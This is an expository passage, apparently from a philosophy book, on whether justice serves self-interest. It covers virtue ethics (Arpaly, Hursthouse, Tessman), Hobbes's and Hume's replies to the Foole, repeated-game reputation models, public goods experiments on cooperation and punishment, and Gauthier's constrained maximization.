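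Arpaly thinks this is the best version of the view because it doesn't require saying that a good person under torture is flourishing. But Hursthouse mostly compares virtuous people with wicked ones, such as Nazis who escaped to Argentina. Arpaly asks about the many people in between, who would never frame a rival for a crime but don't mind stretching the truth on a tax return.

Arpaly's example is Frank, who has a well-paid creative job at a technology company. He leaves the dull work to his colleagues, takes some of the credit for what his subordinates do, and once called in sick to play with his daughter. He had affairs during an unsatisfying first marriage. But he is devoted to his partner, his daughter and two close friends, and he loves playing jazz. He ignores the news because worrying about politics would spoil his sleep. Frank feels no guilt about any of this, and he would not swap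 his life for anyone else's. Arpaly doubts that pressing a button that made him virtuous would benefit him.

Hursthouse argues that good relationships require honesty and unselfishness, which seems true. But Frank has good relationships because he is honest and unselfish with the people he loves. Like many people, he would stay at the mountain pass with a friend but would probably not pay into a fund that mostly benefits strangers. If Hursthouse is right that virtue is like healthy living, it should be impossible to have too much of it. Arpaly compares a life like Frank's to discovering that one cigarette a week is good for you.

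Hursthouse also points out that parents teach their children to be honest and kind for the children's own good, much as they teach them to eat vegetables. Arpaly replies that parents also tell children to say that Dad isn't home, and may discourage a student from giving up a good income to help others. In a story that Israeli kindergarten teachers used to tell, a girl in a new white dress helps a poor old man carry coal and dreads going home with the stains, until an angel turns them into gold. Children understood that the angel was protecting her from her parents.

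Arpaly invented Frank and gave him enough talent and charm to get away with a lot, so real people who behave as he does may be less happy. But Hursthouse's virtuous people need luck too, and she is the one claiming that nothing else is as good a bet. Her case is strong against constant fraud, but it remains unproven against selective cheating without better evidence about people like Frank.

### Virtues that burden the people who have them

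The philosopher Lisa Tessman raises a different problem, which arises when *other* people behave badly. In a book on oppression, she describes "burdened virtues", traits that help people survive or resist oppression but make their own lives worse, sometimes wretched. In *Burdened Virtue*, a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bell (2006) discusses Tessman's example of anger. People who feel only moderate anger at their oppressors have to put up with their own degradation or that of others. If they become as angry as the injustice deserves, the anger may consume them. Tessman claims that under injustice the virtues themselves can undermine a person's life, as vice and outside harm can. The Other Journal's *Bearing One Another's Burdens* (2023) defends this claim.

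Hursthouse's doctor could reply that oppression is bad luck, but it is predictable and affects whole groups of people, so it is harder to set aside than an unexpected illness. Part of Hursthouse's claim might still hold, because some of Tessman's burdened virtues let people live as well as they can when a good life is out of reach, and such a trait could still be the best bet available. Other burdened virtues do nothing for anyone's flourishing at present. People cultivate them so that someone may flourish later, and may themselves be worse off for having them.

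In a review of Tessman's account, Bell objects that Tessman does not say what flourishing consists of, and worries that almost any trait could then count as a burdened virtue. Arrogance, for example, might help an oppressed woman demand respect. Bell also thinks Tessman should have argued for the assumption that great anger is corrosive. These criticisms make it harder to say exactly which virtues are burdened, but they do not show that resisting injustice is good for the person who does it, and often it plainly isn't.

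### Hobbes and Hume on reputation

In his main reply to the Foole, Hobbes relied on self-interest rather than conscience. He argued that we have to judge whether an act is reasonable by what the person could have foreseen, not by how it happened to turn out. Without a government, nobody can survive without allies, and people who think it reasonable to cheat their allies cannot expect to have any. Others will let them into a group only by mistake, which they cannot count on. Rebels who try to seize a kingdom will probably fail, and if they succeed, they teach others to do the same to them.

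Hobbes's reply to the Foole depends on other people finding out about the broken covenant. Hobbes wrote that a man who breaks a covenant thereby "declareth" that he thinks it reasonable to do so, but someone who hides the breach makes no such declaration. The reply therefore answers only a Foole whose breach becomes public.

Hume gave a similar account of promises. People help strangers because they expect the strangers to return the help to keep the exchange going. A promise is a form of words that people invented to make such exchanges safer. Anyone who makes one accepts "the penalty of never being trusted again" if they break it. Hume called self-interest the first obligation to keep promises, and said that a moral sentiment joins it later. Pomona College's lecture notes *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) explain that he needed both because, in a larger society, most people will not hear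 about a broken promise, so self-interest stops being a reliable motive.

Modern writers have turned Hobbes's and Hume's idea into a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the economist Robert Sugden was one of the first, in 1986. The strategy is to cooperate with innocent partners and defect against guilty ones. A person is guilty if they have ever violated an agreement offensively. Defecting against a guilty partner is a defensive violation, so it does not make a person guilty.

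### How likely the future has to be

How far this strategy answers the Foole depends on how much future there is, how many people follow the strategy, and how often betrayals come to light. The payoffs of the two-person game make it possible to work out an example. The calculation that follows is a simple illustration, with cruder assumptions than the models in which Vanderschraaf and others have proved their results:

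- In each round, everyone in a large community meets a randomly chosen partner and plays the game once.
- After each round, the chance of another round is δ (delta).
- A share *c* of the community follows Sugden's strategy. The rest always defect, and everybody knows who they are.
- When a follower betrays another follower, the whole community learns of it before the next round with probability *d*, and otherwise never does.
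- Followers never cooperate again with someone they know to be guilty.
- Nobody defects by accident or accuses an innocent person.

Suppose a follower meets another follower. Betraying them gives 3 instead of 2, an immediate gain of 1. In each later round, a person with a good reputation has a chance *c* of meeting a follower and getting 2, and a chance 1 − *c* of meeting a known defector and getting 1, for an average of 1 + *c*. Someone with a bad reputation gets 1 from everybody, so losing a good reputation lowers the average payoff by *c* in every later round.

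The expected number of later rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Since the community learns of the betrayal only with probability *d*, the expected cost of betrayal is *dc* × δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays if this cost is at least as great as the gain of 1, which is to say if

δ ≥ 1/(1 + *dc*).

Someone who has betrayed a partner without anyone finding out faces the same calculation again, so planning a series of betrayals does not change the condition.

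| Chance of discovery (*d*) | Share who follow the strategy (*c*) | Lowest δ at which cooperation pays | Expected later rounds at that δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 8 |

If everyone follows the strategy and every betrayal comes to light, an even chance of another round is enough to make cooperation worthwhile. If only half the people follow it, the chance has to be 0.8 when half the betrayals come to light, and about 0.89 when a quarter do.

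Only the product of *d* and *c* matters, so widespread defection weakens the reason to cooperate just as secrecy does. Defection can therefore cause more defection. Suppose δ is 0.75 and half of all betrayals come to light. Cooperation is then worthwhile only if at least two-thirds of the community follow the strategy. If a few people drop out and the share falls below two-thirds, the remaining followers have a reason to start betraying one another.

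A larger gain from betrayal raises the required chance of another round. If betrayal gained 2 instead of 1, the condition would be δ ≥ 2/(2 + *dc*), so even with perfect compliance and discovery the chance would have to be at least two-thirds. A worse punishment lowers the required chance. Hobbes thought that an outcast in a war of all against all would die. If outcasts got 0 in every later round instead of 1, a chance of one-third would be enough under perfect conditions. His reply to the Foole is therefore strongest where people depend on one another to survive.

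### Mistakes and forgiveness

Real people sometimes break agreements by accident, and people following the strategy in the example never forgive them. If each person had a one per cent chance of accidentally betraying someone in every round, and everyone always found out, about 63 per cent of the community would be known to have betrayed someone after a hundred rounds, and eventually nobody would cooperate.

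Sugden also studied a more forgiving strategy, in which guilty people regain their innocence by cooperating a set number of times, even while their partners defect against them. Suppose that once is enough, that everyone follows the strategy, and that everyone always learns of betrayals. A person who betrays a partner gains 1 now but gets 0 instead of 2 in the next round, so betrayal brings no net gain if δ is at least 0.5, the same threshold as before. In this example, forgiveness doesn't weaken deterrence, and it lets the community recover from mistakes.

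Sugden proved that if δ is high enough, his strategy is the best reply to itself even when everyone occasionally makes mistakes. He also argued that such strategies are likely to evolve in real communities. If so, that would fill a gap in Hobbes's argument, since Hobbes gave no reason to expect people to treat one another this way.

### The folk theorem

The general result behind these calculations is the *folk theorem*, a family of theorems about games that people play repeatedly without a known end. It got its name because game theorists knew of some of these results before anyone had published a proof. John Nash found the first proof in 1950 but never published it. In the simplest version, two people play the same game repeatedly and can see what the other has done. If both care enough about the future, every pair of average payoffs that the game can produce, and that gives each player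 more than they could guarantee themselves, is the result of some equilibrium.

In the two-person game, each player can always secure 1 by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2, which is more, so an equilibrium of the repeated game can produce it. This helps Hobbes's argument, because keeping agreements can be rational even though no single round gives a reason to do so.

But the theorem covers many other arrangements. Suppose the row player always cooperates, while the column player repeatedly cooperates twice and then defects once. The row player averages about 1.33 per round and the column player about 2.33. If either departs from this pattern, both defect from then on. When the chance of another round is 0.85, neither gains by departing, so the exploited player does best to accept the exploitation. The outcome is Pareto-optimal, like mutual cooperation. Everyone always defecting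 is also an equilibrium, since nobody gains by cooperating alone.

A reputation system does not have to reward good behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on game theory and ethics reports work by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson suggesting that almost any norm can become stable if enough people are willing to punish those who break it. A community can maintain a cruel custom in the same way it maintains honest trade. The folk theorem can therefore explain why people follow a rule without giving any reason to think the rule is good.

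The Foole can use the theorem against Hobbes, who was trying to show that breaking faith is unreasonable. The theorem shows only that keeping faith *can* be reasonable, depending on what others do. If the Foole lives among people who usually defect, he may as well exploit the occasional person who cooperates. He also does best by defecting if the others cooperate whatever he does. A community that stays honest because it punishes cheats may look exactly like an honest one that would never punish anybody, but the Foole's best choice is different in each. So a moral theory that taught everyone to cooperate unconditionally would remove everyone's self-interested reason to comply.

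Kavka, and later the philosopher Brian Skyrms, found another argument for the Foole. Suppose everyone knows that nobody will ever make more than a million agreements, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. Rational people would defect on the millionth agreement because there would be no future cooperation to protect. They would then defect on the one before it for the same reason, and so on back to the first. Skyrms concluded that Hobbes's reply works only if people lack this shared knowledge. In real life they probably do, since few of us know which agreement will be our last.

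Reputation is also harder to use in a larger group such as the ten-person fund. Suppose all ten members contribute as long as nobody has ever defected, and stop for good once somebody does. A defector gains $4 now and loses $5 in every later round, so contributing pays if the chance of another round is at least 4/9. But the members who didn't defect also lose $5 a round. If each member has a one per cent chance of forgetting to pay in each round, somebody will forget in almost one round in ten, and the fund will last about ten rounds on average. The others could instead fine or expel the defector, but that takes effort, and every member would rather someone else did it.

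### Knowing whom to trust

Sugden's strategy works only if people can tell the innocent from the guilty. In the economist Michihiro Kandori's model, partners exchange accurate credentials when they meet, much as a customer shows a merchant a credit card. Kandori acknowledged that he had not considered forged credentials.

Gossip might make cooperation pay. Gaylord and D'Andria wrote a computer simulation in which people exchange lists of known cheats, and those who followed the reputation strategy came to do better than the cheats. Nobody lied in that simulation, but Vanderschraaf extended it so that cheats could list their innocent victims as cheats. Followers who believed these lists punished the victims, and the cheats did better than the honest followers.

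False gossip affects the worked example more than a fall in *d* would, because it reduces the reward for being honest as well as the penalty for cheating. Someone falsely accused suffers the penalty for betrayal without having gained from it. Vanderschraaf thinks communities can solve the problem with institutions such as credit bureaus, which give lenders a shared record of who has paid their debts. Those institutions work only if most of the reports they receive are accurate.

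### The Invisible Foole

Vanderschraaf then imagines that the Foole finds the ring from Glaucon's story, which makes him invisible and lets him look like somebody else. He can make an agreement while disguised as a neighbour, take the benefit and vanish, and the community will blame the neighbour. Real people come close to this power when they rob someone in the dark wearing a mask or buy things with a stolen card number. The Invisible Foole does not care about the health of his soul. His chance of discovery is zero, so in the worked example he would do better to defect unless another round were certain.

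Vanderschraaf nevertheless offers two reasons why the Invisible Foole might do better to keep his agreements, one of which is that the ring might stop working. In Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the people of Melos give the powerful Athenians a similar warning, that they might one day be helpless. Suppose the community forgives ordinary cheats who make amends but never forgives anyone who has used a ring. Vanderschraaf showed that if the chance of exposure in each round and the chance of further rounds are both high enough, the Foole can expect to do worse by using the ring.

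The same payoffs give a rough estimate of how high δ must be, assuming everyone else follows this strategy and ignoring the harm done to people wrongly blamed. A ring user gets 3 from every partner until exposure and 1 in every round afterwards, while an honest person always gets 2. If *q* is the chance of exposure in each round, honesty does as well or better when δ is at least 1/(1 + *q*). With a five per cent chance of exposure, δ has to be at least about 0.95, which means an average of twenty more rounds.

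Vanderschraaf's other argument is meant for an Invisible Foole who is sure that the ring will never fail him. Suppose that each time someone is betrayed, there is some chance that they lose patience and defect against everybody from then on. They then betray their partners, some of whom lose patience too. Eventually cooperation collapses, and the Invisible Foole has nobody left to exploit. Vanderschraaf showed that if the Invisible Foole cares enough about the future, he does better to keep his agreements than to start this process.

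The threat of a collapse in cooperation is a strange reason to be just, because it works only if victims are ready to betray people who have done them no harm. In a larger community, the collapse is likely to take longer to reach the Invisible Foole, so he can take more in the meantime. Vanderschraaf admits that both arguments are inconclusive, since the Invisible Foole has no particular reason to expect other people to respond so harshly. If they are patient and forgiving, and he is confident of keeping the ring, he will do best by cheating them.

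## What experiments show about cooperation among defectors

Economists have tried to find out how patient and forgiving real people are by paying them to play games much like the ten-person fund. We can't learn this from the payoffs alone.

In the usual version, the *public goods game*, each member of a group of four gets 20 tokens, which the experimenters later exchange for money. Members privately decide how many tokens to put into a shared project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so contributing one costs the giver 0.6 and brings the group 1.6. By comparison, each dollar in the fund brings 20 cents to every member and $2 to the group. If all four members of the game contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20. But if one contributes everything and the others nothing, that member ends up with 8 and the others with 28. Each member earns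 most by giving nothing, whatever the others do.

### Why contributions fall

Most people start by giving something. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) summarizes twelve earlier experiments in which people gave, on average, 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens in the first rounds. In the last round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing, and many of the others gave almost nothing.

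Contributions may fall over repeated rounds because people gradually learn that defecting earns them more. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) proposed a different explanation, that many people are conditional cooperators who give less when others give less. They tested this on 44 students at the University of Zurich, who played the game only once and so had no reputation to protect. Each student first chose a contribution, then filled in a table stating how much they would give for each average contribution by the other three members of their group, from 0 to 20 tokens. A throw of a die picked one member of each group to contribute according to their table, while the other three contributed what they had first chosen. Any entry in the table could therefore cost a student money, which gave the students a reason to answer seriously.

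A purely selfish person would enter 0 in every row, and 13 of the 44 students (about 30 per cent) did so. Another 22, half of the students, gave more as the others gave more, though only four matched the others exactly and most gave somewhat less. Six raised their contributions until the others' average reached about 10 tokens and then lowered them. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

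A mixture like this is enough to make cooperation break down. Suppose one member of a four-person group is a free rider who always gives nothing, while the other three start at 10 tokens and then each give the average of what the rest of the group gave in the previous round. Those three give 6.7 tokens in the second round, 4.4 in the third and about a quarter of a token in the tenth. Contributions decline at the same rate in a ten-person group with three free riders. They can also fall without free riders. If four people start at 10 tokens and then each give 90 per cent of the others' average from the previous round, they give less than 4 by the tenth round. Each person follows the same rule throughout, so cooperation can decline without anyone becoming more selfish.

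Later experiments have mostly confirmed the pattern. Thöni and Volk's *Conditional cooperation* (2018) combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 participants and again found that conditional cooperation was the most common behaviour. Free riding was frequent, and very few people gave a substantial amount whatever the others did. So almost nobody in these experiments followed "always contribute", the rule that would leave each member of the fund $5 better off. Gächter and Marino Fages (2023) found similar types of people in groups of different sizes, which makes it more reasonable to apply the results to a group of ten.

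The motives of conditional cooperators are less clear. According to *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, at least 40 per cent of conditional cooperation comes from factors such as confusion about the game. Most of the rest comes from a dislike of unequal outcomes, and very little from a wish to return other people's cooperation. This is a reason not to assume that conditional cooperators have accepted a moral rule about reciprocity. The unravelling still happens, since people who match others out of confusion drag contributions down just as effectively.

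People also change their behaviour with the payoffs. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2022), participants played eight prisoner's dilemmas in which the second player saw the first player's choice before deciding. Few second players were conditional cooperators in all eight games. Second players returned cooperation more often when betrayal would gain them less and when it would hurt the first player more. This fits the idea that conscience discourages betrayal but can be outweighed by a large enough temptation.

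However, people do not always cooperate more when they lose less by it. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* reports that average contributions to a game played once did not rise significantly when experimenters doubled the return on each token from 0.4 to 0.8, which reduced the loss on each token given from 0.6 to 0.2. This may be because participants did not expect one another to give more. In the eight prisoner's dilemmas, the second player knew that the first had cooperated, but people who choose at the same time have to guess what others will do. A conditional cooperator who expects others to contribute the same as before has little reason to change their own contribution.

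### Paying to punish

Fehr and Gächter also tested whether people would pay to punish defectors rather than leave it to others. After each round, their 112 Zurich students saw what the other three members of their group had contributed and could spend tokens to reduce their earnings. Cutting someone's earnings for the round by 10 per cent cost one token, and cutting them by half cost nine. Everyone knew there would be ten rounds, and nobody could link a contribution to the same person's earlier ones.

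If all the players were purely selfish and knew this about one another, none would pay to punish in the last round. By the backward reasoning that Skyrms used against Hobbes, they would not punish or contribute in any earlier round either. But the students did contribute and punish. Each played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, some in groups that stayed the same and others in groups that the experimenters reshuffled every round. The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens.

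| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Reshuffled groups, all rounds** | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| **Reshuffled groups, last round** | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| **Fixed groups, all rounds** | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| **Fixed groups, last round** | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The students mostly punished people who gave less than the rest of the group, and punished them more the further they fell short. At first this lowered the groups' earnings, because punishment cost tokens to give and to receive. Fixed groups earned more with punishment than without it from the fourth round onwards, and about 20 per cent more in the last round. Reshuffled groups earned more with punishment only in the last two rounds.

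In Zurich, people who contributed had little to fear from punishment, but that was not true everywhere. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar experiment with 1,120 university students in 16 cities, who could spend one token to take three from somebody else. In every city, some students punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this *antisocial punishment*. It was rare in Boston, but in some cities students punished these people as harshly as they punished free riders.

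The table lists six of the cities, from the least antisocial punishment to the most, with average contributions out of 20.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Without punishment, the students in Muscat gave slightly more than those in Boston, so they did not start out less willing to cooperate. Allowing punishment nearly doubled contributions in Boston but did nothing in Muscat. Across all 16 cities, it raised contributions in 11 and made no significant difference in the other five.

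Revenge probably explains much of the antisocial punishment. In most cities, students did more of it after somebody had punished them in the previous round. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that low contributors may resent do-gooders for making them look bad. Some of the riders who turned on Christophe Bassons, known as "Mister Clean", may have felt that way, though he had also criticized them in public.

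Antisocial punishment was harsher where the rule of law was weak and where people were readier to excuse tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare-dodging. This is only a correlation, and the students in one city may not be typical of their country. But if the pattern holds more widely, private punishment is a less promising substitute for government, because people would be most likely to punish cooperators where they could not rely on the courts.

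A much larger study, *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025), lowers the estimate of how much punishment helps, even when participants come from similar backgrounds. Its 7,100 online participants played 360 versions of the game, which varied 14 features at once, including the return on contributions, the number of rounds (1 to 30) and the size of the group (2 to 20). The ten-person fund falls within these ranges.

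Punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of what people had in the first wave of online experiments, and from 74 to 82 per cent in the second. In the earlier Zurich experiments, it had raised them by around 40 percentage points or more. The online increases were smaller partly because participants already gave a lot without punishment, which left less room for improvement.

Average earnings fell when punishment was allowed. Alsobay and colleagues put earnings on a scale where 0 is what a group gets if nobody contributes and 1 is what it gets if everybody contributes everything. In the first wave, the average fell from 0.71 to 0.63. In the fund, that would be like each member gaining $3.15 instead of $3.55. In the second wave it fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, which could be chance. The effect varied widely between versions of the game. Punishment reduced earnings from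 0.72 to 0.40 in one version and raised them from 0.63 to 0.81 in another.

The best predictor of whether punishment would help was whether participants could talk to one another. Longer games made punishment more useful only when participants could talk. In the Zurich experiment, however, students who could not talk still ended up better off after a few rounds, which suggests that the earlier success depended on details of that experiment. Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 other people to forecast the second wave of results. None of them did as well as a statistical model, and the academics' combined forecast was barely better than giving the same average answer every time.

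The punisher's motives may matter too. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, 3,099 people decided how to split $20 with someone else while a third person could punish them. They were less likely to split the money evenly if the third person earned money by punishing. Someone who profits from a fine has a reason to impose it on anybody, so the fine does not clearly signal that its target did wrong. These results suggest that people also care why they are being punished, whereas Hobbes's argument for government considers only whether the penalty is greater than the expected gain from cheating.

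### Honesty when nobody can check

Glaucon doubted that anyone with a ring of invisibility would stay honest. Gächter and Schulz (2016), in *Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations across Societies*, tested a small version of this situation with 2,568 students in 23 countries. Each student sat alone in a cubicle, rolled a die twice in a cup and reported the first roll. A report of 1 to 5 earned that number of money units, and a 6 earned nothing. Nobody else saw the die, so the experimenters could not catch any individual lying, but they could compare the average claim with the 2.5 units expected from honest reports.

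"Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies" tested whether people lie more in countries where more people break rules, using an index built from data on corruption, tax evasion and undemocratic politics. The data were from 2003, at least eight years before the experiments, when the students who took part were too young to have affected them. Students claimed 3.17 units of money on average in countries with less rule-breaking and 3.53 in countries with more. If everyone had lied as profitably as possible, the average would have been 5.

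Many students seem to have bent the rule rather than ignored it. Someone who reports the better of two rolls instead of the first is lying, but can truthfully say the number came up. If everybody did this, the average claim would be 3.47, close to the result in the countries with more rule-breaking. Gächter and Schulz think people want to see themselves as honest, and judge how much dishonesty this allows by what they see around them.

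Hardly anyone would falsely report a 6, so multiplying the share of students who reported a 6 by six gives an estimate of the share who were completely honest. This estimate averaged 49 per cent across the countries and was lower where rule-breaking was common. The estimates for single countries, which run from 4 to 87 per cent, are much less reliable because each depends on the few students who reported a 6. About 16 per cent of students lied to get the maximum payment, and that share was no higher in countries with more rule-breaking.

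Nearly half of these students told the truth when a lie was safe and would have earned them money, so Glaucon was too pessimistic, at least about small sums. But they had much less to gain than a shepherd with a chance at the throne, and they would have been cheating an experimenter rather than a neighbour. The results also do not prove that living among cheats makes people dishonest, because a country's culture might cause both public corruption and private lying. If surroundings do have this effect, widespread defection weakens conscience as well as making a good reputation less valuable.

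### Whether good people are happier

Hursthouse claimed that virtue is the only reliable bet for a good life, and Arpaly replied with an invented example. Sun, Wu and Goodwin's *Are moral people happier?* compared how happy people said they were with how moral others thought them. In the first study, people close to two groups of American undergraduates (221 and 228 students) rated the students' characters. In the second, coworkers rated Chinese employees. The third compared people whom acquaintances had named as among the most moral, the least moral or the most average they knew.

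Psyche's *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others?* reports that the researchers measured people's morals by others' judgements because they did not expect people to be candid about their own. The researchers also asked Americans which personality traits matter most morally, and they named compassion, respectfulness, honesty, fairness, loyalty and dependability.

People with better moral reputations were generally happier and found more meaning in their lives. This is evidence against the idea that decency usually makes people less happy, and it gives Hursthouse some support. But perhaps happy people find it easier to be kind.

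A more serious difficulty is that the researchers measured reputation. Glaucon's unjust man, whom everyone thinks just, would get an excellent score, and he might be happy too. If people are happier because others think well of them, the appearance of virtue benefits them, as the Foole might have said. Arpaly's Frank would also score well if the researchers asked his partner and his two close friends, who see the best of him, but much worse if they asked the colleagues who do his dull work.

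Pringle, Sun and Carlson, in *What is the moral person like?*, used ratings of 458 people to distinguish the part of a person's moral character that they and others agree on from the parts that only they or only others see. Agreement is better evidence than reputation alone, but a person and their friends can still both be wrong. *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness* advises humility about measuring how good somebody is overall, and finds similar but milder difficulties in measuring particular traits like honesty. We also learn little from an average about the people Tessman had in mind, who suffer greatly for their virtues because others treat them unjustly.

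### From what people do to what they ought to do

Experiments can show which moral demands people will keep meeting, and in what conditions, but not which demands are right. The results in Muscat, for example, don't show that generous contributors deserve to lose money. Some theories still depend on what people will do. Rule consequentialists who count the effort of teaching a rule must consider that very few people contribute unconditionally, since teaching them to do so would probably take more effort than teaching them to match others. A Kantian can accept the same finding without changing their view of what duty requires.

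How people behave in one setting is also a poor guide to what they can do. In one of Fehr and Gächter's groups, all four members gave nothing in the last round without punishment and their full 20 tokens in the last round with it. Someone who saw only the first of these rounds might have concluded that full contribution was too much to ask of them.

The experiments don't settle whether conditional cooperators are rational. The 22 students were willing to give more when strangers gave more, even though they would play the game only once and would lose 0.6 tokens for every token they gave. Perhaps they cared about something besides tokens, or were confused. Or perhaps the standard by which their choice was a mistake is wrong, as Gauthier came to believe.

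## Changing the standard of rational choice

Neither reputation nor punishment could give the Zurich students who matched strangers' contributions a self-interested reason to cooperate, and guilt could do so only for those who felt it. David Gauthier tried to show that cooperating can be rational without any of these incentives. He reversed his 1967 view in his 1983 lectures and in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), arguing that people can have a non-moral reason to be moral because the usual theory of rational choice is mistaken.

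### The egoist's opportunities

An egoist, in Gauthier's sense, need not be selfish. Egoists always choose whatever best serves their own aims, given what they expect others to do, and those aims could include supporting a charity. Egoists who leave the fund empty can blame one another and say that the sensible remedy is to change the payoffs, for example by appointing someone to collect the money. An egoist might even warn the others that egoism is self-defeating, because he gains if they believe him. Gauthier accepted that pointing to the group's loss does not answer these points, so he had to show that each person loses by being an egoist.

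He argued that egoists make the most of their opportunities but get worse opportunities than other people. Nobody wants to make an agreement with someone they can see will break it as soon as that benefits him. The egoist therefore never gets to choose between cooperating with a partner and betraying him.

A constrained maximizer does their part in a joint arrangement if the result will be close to fair and Pareto-optimal, and if they expect to end up better off than if nobody cooperated. Otherwise they act as a straightforward maximizer would. They therefore cooperate only conditionally, and they avoid being exploited by egoists when they can.

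Suppose that everyone can see everyone else's disposition, which Gauthier called transparency. In the two-person game, two constrained maximizers cooperate and get 2 each. Any other pair defect and get 1 each, since a constrained maximizer will not cooperate with a straightforward maximizer. If a share *r* of the population are constrained maximizers, each of them can expect 2*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + *r*, while a straightforward maximizer can expect 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the choice of disposition as a game in which constrained maximization never does worse than straightforward maximization and sometimes does better.

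The argument does not depend on meeting the same people again. Gauthier imagined people who each know they will face only one such situation in their lives. A person still does better by being disposed to cooperate if others can recognize her disposition. But when her partner cooperates, she gets 2 when she could have had 3 by defecting, and no later benefit makes up the difference. Her choice therefore differs from cooperating to protect a reputation, which is still maximizing over a longer period.

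Gauthier denied that constrained maximization is just a cleverer kind of egoism, though it may look like one. He called the choice to become a cooperator "the egoist's last act as an egoist". He argued that egoism is a way of choosing between actions, and that people who give it up for selfish reasons have still given it up.

Constrained maximizers also need to know what counts as a fair arrangement. In the two-person game, mutual cooperation is the only Pareto-optimal outcome that is better for both players than mutual defection. Other situations have many such outcomes. Gauthier's rule for choosing among them was to minimize the largest proportion of possible gain that anyone gives up. Suppose Ann could gain at most $10 from a project without making Ben worse off, Ben could gain at most $40 without making Ann worse off, and they can arrange any mixture in between. Under the rule, each gives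 up half, so Ann gets $5 and Ben gets $20. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, points out that the argument for being disposed to cooperate does not depend on this view of fairness, so a critic can reject the bargaining rule and still accept constrained maximization.

### How well people have to read one another

Real people are not transparent. Gauthier described them as *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Whether it pays to be a constrained maximizer then depends on three numbers:

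- *r* is the share of the population who are constrained maximizers.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a straightforward maximizer who meets a constrained maximizer will exploit them.

In all other cases both people defect and get 1. A constrained maximizer gets 1 more than this by cooperating with another, which happens with probability *rp*. They get 1 less when a straightforward maximizer exploits them, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. Their expected payoff is therefore

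1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*.

A straightforward maximizer gets 2 more than the basic payoff by exploiting a constrained maximizer, which happens with probability *rq*, so the expected payoff is

1 + 2*rq*.

Constrained maximization pays better if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*. Moving the terms in *q* to one side gives *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, and dividing by *rq* gives

*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

Gauthier used the payoffs 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. These are the two-person game's payoffs divided by three, so the condition is the same.

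| Share who are constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must be above | If *p* is 0.8, *q* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.07 |

In the first row, one person is deciding whether to be an egoist in a population that otherwise consists of constrained maximizers. Even there, constrained maximization is the better choice only if constrained maximizers recognise one another more than twice as often as the egoist would exploit one of them. If people could only guess at one another's dispositions, *p* would be no higher than *q*, and constrained maximization would never be the better choice. If nobody could ever exploit constrained maximizers, constrained maximization would be the better choice whenever there was at least one other to cooperate with.

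The argument therefore gets weaker as constrained maximizers become rarer. When only a tenth of people are constrained maximizers, each of them meets nine potential exploiters for every potential partner, so they have to be very good at telling the two apart. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2. If half the population are constrained maximizers, they average 1.3 and straightforward maximizers average 1.2. If a fifth are, they average 1.0 and straightforward maximizers 1.08. The two do equally well when the share is one-third, so if people tend to adopt whichever disposition does better, cooperation spreads above that share and dies out below it. Gauthier's argument may therefore give people a reason to keep cooperating when enough others do, but it gives the first few cooperators hardly any reason to start.

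Larger temptations, such as that of the Foole's heir who could seize a kingdom, also make the condition harder to meet. If the payoff for betraying a cooperator were 10 instead of 3, *p*/*q* would have to be above 8 + 1/*r*. With half the population cooperating, the threshold would rise from 3 to 10.

The condition leaves out another kind of mistake, in which one constrained maximizer misjudges another and defects while the other cooperates. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this possibility to Gauthier's model. With the payoffs of the two-person game, such mistakes do constrained maximizers no harm on average, since each is as likely to gain 2 from one as to lose 1. Franssen's main objection is that Gauthier's argument works only for a single person entering a population whose members follow fixed rules. Gauthier lets each person take *r* as given. But if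 everyone is choosing a disposition at once, *r* depends on what they all choose, and each person has to guess the others' choices before knowing which disposition is better. If the population could settle at either extreme, a rational person cannot tell from the calculation alone which to expect.

### Pretending to be a cooperator

An egoist who accepts all this may decide to look like a constrained maximizer without becoming one. He would get the trust and keep the option of betrayal. Gauthier admitted that pretending could sometimes be the best policy, but denied that anyone had shown it always is. Other people may be too good at detecting the pretense, or the egoist may find it too much of a strain, and then the best way to get the benefits of cooperation is to become a constrained maximizer.

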